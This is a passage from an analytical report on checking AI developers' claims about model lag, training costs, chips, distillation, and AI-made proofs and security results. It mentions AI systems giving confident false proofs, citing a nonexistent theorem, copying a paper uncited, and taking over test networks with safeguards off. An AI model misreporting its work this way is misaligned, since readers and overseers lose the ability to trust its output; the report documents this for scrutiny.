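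Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench, a drawback of any secret test. But V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by about as much on two tests that CAISI's secrecy affects less. ARC Prize wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and CAISI describes its hacking challenges as public.

CAISI's scoring of ARC-AGI-2 doesn't seem to have inflated the American models' scores either. A reader's comment under *how far behind are open models* gives ARC Prize's official scores as about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI, which averages the puzzles differently, scored both models about six points lower.

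People outside government found a similar lag, which is the best answer to the charge of bias. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. Recent open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The results for Chinese open-weight models alone were about the same.

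Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI put the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, and at four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Chinese developers had been 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 but that the gap had shrunk to about four months in some cases, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore at the high end but not implausible. It is much less clear whether the gap is widening.

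### American developers choose their tests too

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 in November 2026 with graphs that were somewhat selected, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Many compare scores with cost, which suits OpenAI's cheaper models, and the first plots Claude Fable 5.2 at its very expensive maximum setting. Some include only OpenAI's models. In Artificial Analysis's results, Fable 5.2 still led at that maximum setting, but the leading models tied at 62 when Fable ran one level lower.

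*How far behind are open models* found that Chinese models lagged American ones by about four months more on private tests than on public ones. The lag should be about the same on both if developers in the two countries tuned their models to public benchmarks equally. The longer lag on private tests is the best evidence for discounting Chinese developers' claims more than American ones, but it has other possible explanations. To keep their questions secret, private testers often rent open-weight models from outside hosts instead of using the developer's servers, and a faulty host could lower the scores. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems could also have raised American scores on one of the private tests.

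CAISI's results are harder to explain that way, because CAISI ran the models itself and first reproduced the developers' own scores. When a Chinese developer says its model matches a two-month-old American one, a reasonable guess is that on unfamiliar tasks it will perform like an American model about six months old, though this could easily be off by two months in either direction. American developers' comparisons deserve suspicion too, but there is no similar estimate of how much to discount them.

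### Open weights and unreleased models

Chinese developers' claims are often easier to check because their models' weights are public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without using the developers' servers. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can repeat the test on the same model years later, which is impossible with OpenAI's unreleased preview of o3. This openness can make Chinese developers look worse than they are, because outsiders have more chances to find a claim that fails.

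In practice, few people can run the largest models. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ITHome puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Most testers will have to rent access from a host, which may introduce faults. CAISI first reproduces a published score, which is a good safeguard. For GLM-5.2, it also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

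On the American side, the main difficulty is that the best models may not be public. Lags based on release dates leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model may have been ready 114 days before it released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller version of Mythos. Adding those 114 days would raise K3's lag from 1.5 months to more than five on Artificial Analysis's index, and from about five to about nine on Epoch's. That would overstate the gap, though, because Moonshot must also have finished K3 some time before announcing it.

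For customers, only the gap between released models matters. Estimating the gap between the companies also requires accounting for unreleased models and asking how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In July 2026, scaling01 projected from the trend on Epoch's index that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the delay would be 11 months, twice K3's lag on the same index. The projection may prove too pessimistic about Chinese progress, because K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index by early November. Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

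## Claims about training cost and computing power

Outsiders almost never repeat a training run to check what it cost, because doing so would take millions of dollars and the original training data, which developers rarely release. Instead, they check whether the published numbers are consistent with each other. The best-known cost claim, DeepSeek's $5.6 million for its V3 model, passes this check as the cost of one training run, although much of the press treated it as covering far more.

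### The V3 training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and prices them at $2 each:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

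The $2 is an assumed rental price, and at $4 an hour the total would be $11.2 million.

Anyone can check the hours against the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two when the model makes a prediction and four when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so pre-training took about

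6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That computation works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, or about 330 trillion over all 2.788 million chip-hours. An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion per second at 16-bit precision, so DeepSeek would have needed roughly a third of the chip's peak speed. It did much of the work at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high.

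For comparison, Willison reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens using 30.84 million chip hours. The same formula gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, almost exactly DeepSeek's speed. V3 took one-eleventh of the hours because it uses about one-eleventh as many parameters per token, so its low cost doesn't require implausible engineering.

The check would have exposed a large understatement of the hours. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 hours, each chip would have had to run at over 90% of even its peak 8-bit speed, which is unrealistic for a run of this size.

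Outsiders can count V3's parameters because its weights are public, but the check relies on DeepSeek's own figures for tokens and hours. If DeepSeek had halved both figures, the calculated speed would be the same. The check also can't show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s, which the US doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China, because the two chips have the same computing power.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

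DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part matters.) The figure also excludes salaries and chip purchases. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early R1 model, whose development probably isn't included in the 5,000 hours of post-training.

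The omitted research was substantial. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article, report that a memory-saving method V3 inherited from V2 took a team several months to develop. They estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the servers' cost at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million.

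A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply all of V3's training chip-hours in 56 hours. At the article's average of $32,000 per chip, just buying the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster would cost about $65 million, though DeepSeek could reuse them for other models.

These estimates are much less certain than DeepSeek's figure for the single run. They appear to come from SemiAnalysis's model of the chip market, not from DeepSeek's accounts. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which uses some of them for trading. Patel and colleagues are confident only that hardware spending was well over $500 million. That threshold is less than a third of their main estimate but about 90 times the cost of the V3 run.

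Many accounts did not distinguish the cost of one training run from a company's total spending. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives $6 million as the cost to train "DeepSeek". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* attributes roughly $6 million to R1 and compares it with "the investments made by leading U.S. laboratories", which cover far more than one run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called the numbers in circulation "not yet true", but added that this mostly referred to the public reaction, because DeepSeek had disclosed what its figure left out.

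It is fairer to compare the costs of individual training runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million to train. Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was still much cheaper than either, perhaps by a factor of 5 to 15, but comparing its training run with a company's whole budget exaggerates the difference to a factor of hundreds or thousands.

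### DeepSeek-R1's $294,000

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3 and released it in January 2025 without saying how much computing it had used. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding the size of its chip fleet. In September 2025 the company reported a cost of $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour, with the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

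The cost table in the updated preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by trial and error, $82,000 for R1 itself, and $10,000 for creating examples for R1 to learn from. Running 512 chips for 198 hours and then for another 80 hours comes to about 142,000 chip hours, and creating the examples took another 5,000.

A rough estimate of the computation involved is also consistent with R1-Zero's share. The model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens (an assumption), generating them and training on them would take about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. That is about 4% of what the chips could theoretically do in the time at 16-bit precision. Such a low percentage is plausible because generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training on existing text.

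Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 excludes earlier work, including trials of a smaller model on Nvidia A100 chips. It also excludes the cost of V3 itself, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. The two figures total about $5.9 million. Yet ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* described an industry-leading model created "on a pittance". TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* mentions the 80 hours for R1 but omits the 198 hours for R1-Zero, which accounted for most of the cost.

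Peer review made R1's training method easier to check, but the reviewers did not audit DeepSeek's spending on computing. The cluster DeepSeek disclosed for R1 was a quarter the size of V3's, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it trained R1 on a huge number of undisclosed chips.

### Developers that publish less

DeepSeek disclosed more than most of its American rivals. Meta published chip hours for Llama 3.1, which anyone can use to estimate a cost. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training its models cost "much more" than $100 million but, according to TechSpot, gave no detailed figures. Nobody can check his statement with arithmetic because it doesn't include chip hours, token counts or parameter counts.

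Outsiders can still roughly estimate the cost of training if they have a figure for the total number of operations. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, lists 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Pre-training V3 cost about $1.6 million per 10^24 operations. At that rate, Grok 4 would have cost about $800 million and Qwen3-Max about $24 million. Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the companies may have paid different prices or used their chips less efficiently.

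The total of 1.5 × 10^25 training operations for Qwen3-Max is plausible but may be somewhat high. Luong lists the model as having 1 trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. To reach that total, it would have to use about 69 billion parameters per token, or 7% of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%, and Luong's figures for Moonshot's Kimi K2 imply 3.2%.

### Disputes over chips

Several American allegations concern chips that the US bars companies from selling to China. In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to PhoneArena. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it. DeepSeek reportedly denied using Blackwells and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei chips.

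In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official wouldn't say how the government knew this, and that DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips, which makes the allegation hard to disprove because a lack of traces would be consistent with it.

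Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay calling for tighter export controls, repeats the allegation but attributes it to government and media reports, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. It acknowledges that the controls didn't cover this, because they restrict chip sales but not remote access.

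Remote access also complicates the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand. Moonshot had not commented when ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reported the claim.

### Disputes over distillation

Distillation can lower a developer's costs because training on answers from a rival's model lets it skip some expensive research. Nearly everyone who has spoken about it has an interest in the outcome. American developers compete with the companies they accuse, and the US and Chinese governments are backing their own industries.

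OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though its base model had learned from the web, including any AI-written text there. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without such copying. The replications are decent evidence that R1 didn't need OpenAI's examples, but they don't show that DeepSeek never used any.

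Lawfare reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had detected distillation campaigns. Anthropic gave the most detailed account. According to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate, it alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". That is a large number for late-stage training, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples. But Anthropic decided which exchanges counted, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. After the White House made similar accusations in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

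Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable for Kimi K3 but gave no proof. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to this. There was some public evidence, however. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained Claude's answers, but it doesn't show whether they came from Fable or an older Claude, or whether Moonshot collected them deliberately.

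ASCII.jp reported doubts about the timing because, by its account, Fable came out on 1 July and K3's preview followed on 16 July. Fifteen days is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be enough for a late stage of training. DeepSeek completed the last stage of R1's training in about four days.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and calling it the core of their development strategy. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the Chinese embassy rejected this as a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry and that the six companies didn't immediately respond.

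The agencies got at least one detail wrong. Their list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek did release updates to V3 later that year, so the agencies may only have gotten the dates wrong. Still, the mistake is a reason not to accept the rest of the list without evidence.

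American companies face similar accusations. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports one from the Chinese government. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Such an admission is stronger evidence than a rival's count of suspicious accounts.

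The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the "true cost" of distilled data. Buying such data would probably cost too little to matter much. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges had returned 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens (both numbers are assumed for illustration), the total would have been $480,000. American companies spent far more developing the models behind those answers, but DeepSeek would have avoided that cost rather than left it out of its accounts.

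## Discoveries and security abilities checked by proof, experts and governments

Whether outsiders confirm a discovery, and how soon, depends largely on how hard it is to check. Mathematicians can verify some counterexamples overnight, and a computer can check a formal proof. Checking an ordinary research proof takes several experts, and checking a new material takes a laboratory. Of 13 prominent claims about discoveries and hacking ability between October 2025 and December 2026, ten held up, two needed corrections and one failed so clearly that OpenAI staff took it back.

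### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The failed claim was that GPT-5's solutions were new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems open for decades and partly solved 11 others. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of them on a website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025).

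On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. Finding those papers was useful, and the solutions in them may all be correct, but GPT-5 hadn't discovered those solutions.

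A literature search can refute a claim of novelty but never fully confirm it, because an older solution may still turn up. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) limits its claim accordingly, describing a proof by an AI system called Aristotle as the first recognized case of AI solving an Erdős problem on its own, with no earlier solution found "as of the date of this writing". A computer had verified the proof, but people had to search for earlier solutions.

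### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set up a trial called First Proof to test how well AI handles research problems whose solutions aren't online. They posted ten problems that they had solved but not published, and released the solutions about a week later. In the organizers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof for one of those two problems was already in the literature.

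OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered this to at least five and acknowledged that the solution to problem 2 was wrong. Several others were still under review.

Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, answered six of ten problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that most of the experts they consulted judged each answer correct. The experts disagreed only on problem 8, where two of seven thought the proof left out too much detail.

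Together, the two companies had announced 12 likely solutions, 11 of which still stood at the end of February. But the companies had gathered the expert opinions themselves, and some of Google's experts were partly affiliated with Google. First Proof's organizers never formally graded the answers. Some answers were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI*.

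Both companies also used human judgment to choose their answers. Google ran two versions of Aletheia, which got four and five of their six answers right, and reached six by picking the better answer to each problem. OpenAI picked the best of a few attempts on some problems. Its staff also suggested strategies for the model to retry and, after hearing from experts, asked it to expand parts of proofs. First Proof's rules barred human mathematical input, but Nature points out that nobody could independently check whether teams had followed them.

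The organizers fixed most of these issues in a second round in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. They removed the systems' names from the answers and recruited 30 expert referees, assigning two or three to each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

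| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and others) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. A technical fault left ProofCouncil with only nine answers, and faults also corrupted some of Momus's runs.

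Of the 39 answers, 17 (44%) passed, compared with 11 of the 12 that the companies had announced in February. The problems and models were different, but much of the gap is probably because the companies put forward only the answers they believed in, while the referees in June graded every answer. About five of OpenAI's ten attempts in February succeeded, which is a similar rate.

The referees' reports show why checking ordinary proofs takes so much work. The AI systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known result at the decisive step, an error that a non-expert would have trouble finding. On problem 4, it cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem.

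A correct proof could still have serious faults. Three systems solved problem 2 by closely following a published paper, in some places line by line, and two of them didn't cite it. The referees passed these answers because the mathematics was right, but said a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a person had submitted it.

### The unit distance conjecture

Experts gave a much clearer verdict on an OpenAI result from May 2026. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős posed in 1946. An ordinary square grid gives about 2n pairs, and Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

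OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that produce many more pairs at the right distance.

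*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by nine outside mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, presents a shorter, more general version of the proof. This version gives a δ of only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed value above zero disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised δ to 0.014.

Rewriting a proof is a demanding check, because it is hard to simplify an argument without understanding it. But the nine people named don't count as nine separate checks. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, but he also wrote that he lacks the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail. Daniel Litt knows the relevant theory and quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct.

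The mathematicians said that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation. Bloom, who had objected to the 2025 claim, called the original proof completely valid but said people had significantly improved it.

OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced this one because the model solved it. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many problems were in the collection. This doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but without the number nobody can estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

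### Counterexamples and formal proofs

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was even easier to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Proposed in 1939, it was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result appeared on a Sunday afternoon and that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

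Few results are that easy to check by hand. A computer can check longer proofs if someone writes them in a language such as Lean. The code has to spell out every step, and a program checks that each one follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

OpenAI used Lean for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that even the best method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose worst-case number of steps grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ above zero.

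OpenAI found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Three computer scientists, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to examine and explain the proof, but said their involvement shouldn't count as certification. Anthropic published its own refutation, also found by an internal model, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

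### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean guarantees that the formal statement in the code follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture, since one wrong definition could turn a famous problem into an easy one. They also have to check that the code doesn't assume something it should have proved.

The formal statement can also be weaker than the one in the accompanying paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof for 3-SAT establishes a slightly slower running time than OpenAI's paper does. That time is still fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, but the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's stronger result.

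Lean also can't show who had an idea. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time in three dimensions. This settled a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million award. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and checked the result in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

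The proof is correct, but credit for it is disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Resolving the credit dispute would require records of who worked on what and when, most of which would be private.

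Human help is also hard to measure from outside. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, with Lean proofs for all of them, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. OpenAI said its staff had prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalized the proofs, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its failed attempts.

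### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI disclosed more about its failures in October, when it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That suggests a success rate of very roughly 9%, though one group may cover several problems and OpenAI left out minor results.

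Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two. It revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with faults is probably higher, because OpenAI says it found these in its own audit, and outsiders had hardly started reading. OpenAI said it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. If all 17 faulty manuscripts came from that half, the known fault rate there would be nearly 5%.

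A correct proof doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of how the model found it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat this as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI hasn't released the prompts either.

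Engadget also says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible because few people could have checked 722 manuscripts by then.

The same advisory group warned companies against choosing who gets early access to a result. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the group was concerned that selection would be biased and that companies would borrow the reputation of the experts they chose. Later that month, OpenAI nevertheless arranged for selected experts to review its results on 3-SAT and quantum field theory. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, the experts are unpaid and free to publish their own conclusions, which reduces the problem. The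 physics reviewers decided to write their own account before OpenAI released the model's work, so other physicists couldn't check the work when OpenAI announced the result.

### Materials and laboratory work

Claims of discovery in experimental science can't be settled by checking a proof. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, partly guided by data from Google DeepMind. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the team's measurements and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that others were already known.

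Google DeepMind's list of 2.2 million predicted crystals, published at the same time, met a similar objection. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Computers can predict materials like these far faster than chemists can make and measure them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some evidence against the fear that those models could turn beginners into capable biologists, but models from mid-2025 are far weaker than current ones.

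### HAWK

Claims about breaking codes are often easier to confirm, because specialists can check the mathematics of an attack without using it on anyone. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and it was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic reported on 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Key strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

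HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Their withdrawal is very strong confirmation because they knew the design best and had the most reason to defend it. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk.

### The UK institute's hacking tests

Developers also rate how dangerous their models are, and outsiders need special access to check those ratings. A developer could benefit from a low rating, which would mean fewer restrictions, or from a high one, which would advertise the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute uses simulated company networks to test models' hacking abilities, including those of Kimi K3.

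In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network, which supported Anthropic's high assessment of its hacking ability. By December the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

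The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. The network was a realistic target in some respects, because its builders had hardened it and had not deliberately planted a way in.

Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an attack and stop it. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The results are still good evidence that OpenAI was right to rate the models' abilities highly, but they don't show how often an attack on a well-defended company would succeed.

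### Counting the outcomes

The table covers the claims from October 2025 onwards that had a clear outcome. Each announcement counts once, even if it contained many results, and a claim counts as corrected if the developer had to withdraw or change part of it.

| Claim | Date | Main check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | October 2025 | Existing literature | Withdrawn |
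| Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 | January 2026 | Lean and a literature search | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's six First Proof solutions | February 2026 | Experts | Corrected to at least five |
| Google's six First Proof solutions | February 2026 | Experts Google consulted | Confirmed |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | April 2026 | UK institute | Confirmed |
| Unit distance disproof | May 2026 | Nine mathematicians | Confirmed |
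| Jacobian counterexample | July 2026 | Direct calculation | Confirmed |
| Attack on HAWK | July 2026 | HAWK's designers | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's ten results | August 2026 | Lean | Confirmed |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | September 2026 | Lean | Confirmed, credit disputed |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | October 2026 | OpenAI's audit and partly Lean | Corrected |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | October 2026 | Lean and further proofs | Confirmed |
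| Astra models' hacking ability | December 2026 | UK institute | Confirmed |

These 13 claims attracted enough attention for someone to check them and for others to report the outcome, so they are not a random sample. Ten of them (77%) were confirmed, but a less famous claim could easily be less likely to hold up. The count would also change if each of the 722 manuscripts were counted separately. Google's First Proof result is the weakest of the ten confirmations because Google organized the expert review itself.

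Lean had checked every main result in four of the announcements in the table, and all four held up. This is partly because developers can run Lean before they announce anything. If the 3-SAT proof had contained a fatal error, OpenAI would probably have found it on 17 October and never published the claim. OpenAI had no comparable check available for the six First Proof solutions, so it learned about its mistake from outside experts after announcing the solutions.

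## Claims about faster work and automated research

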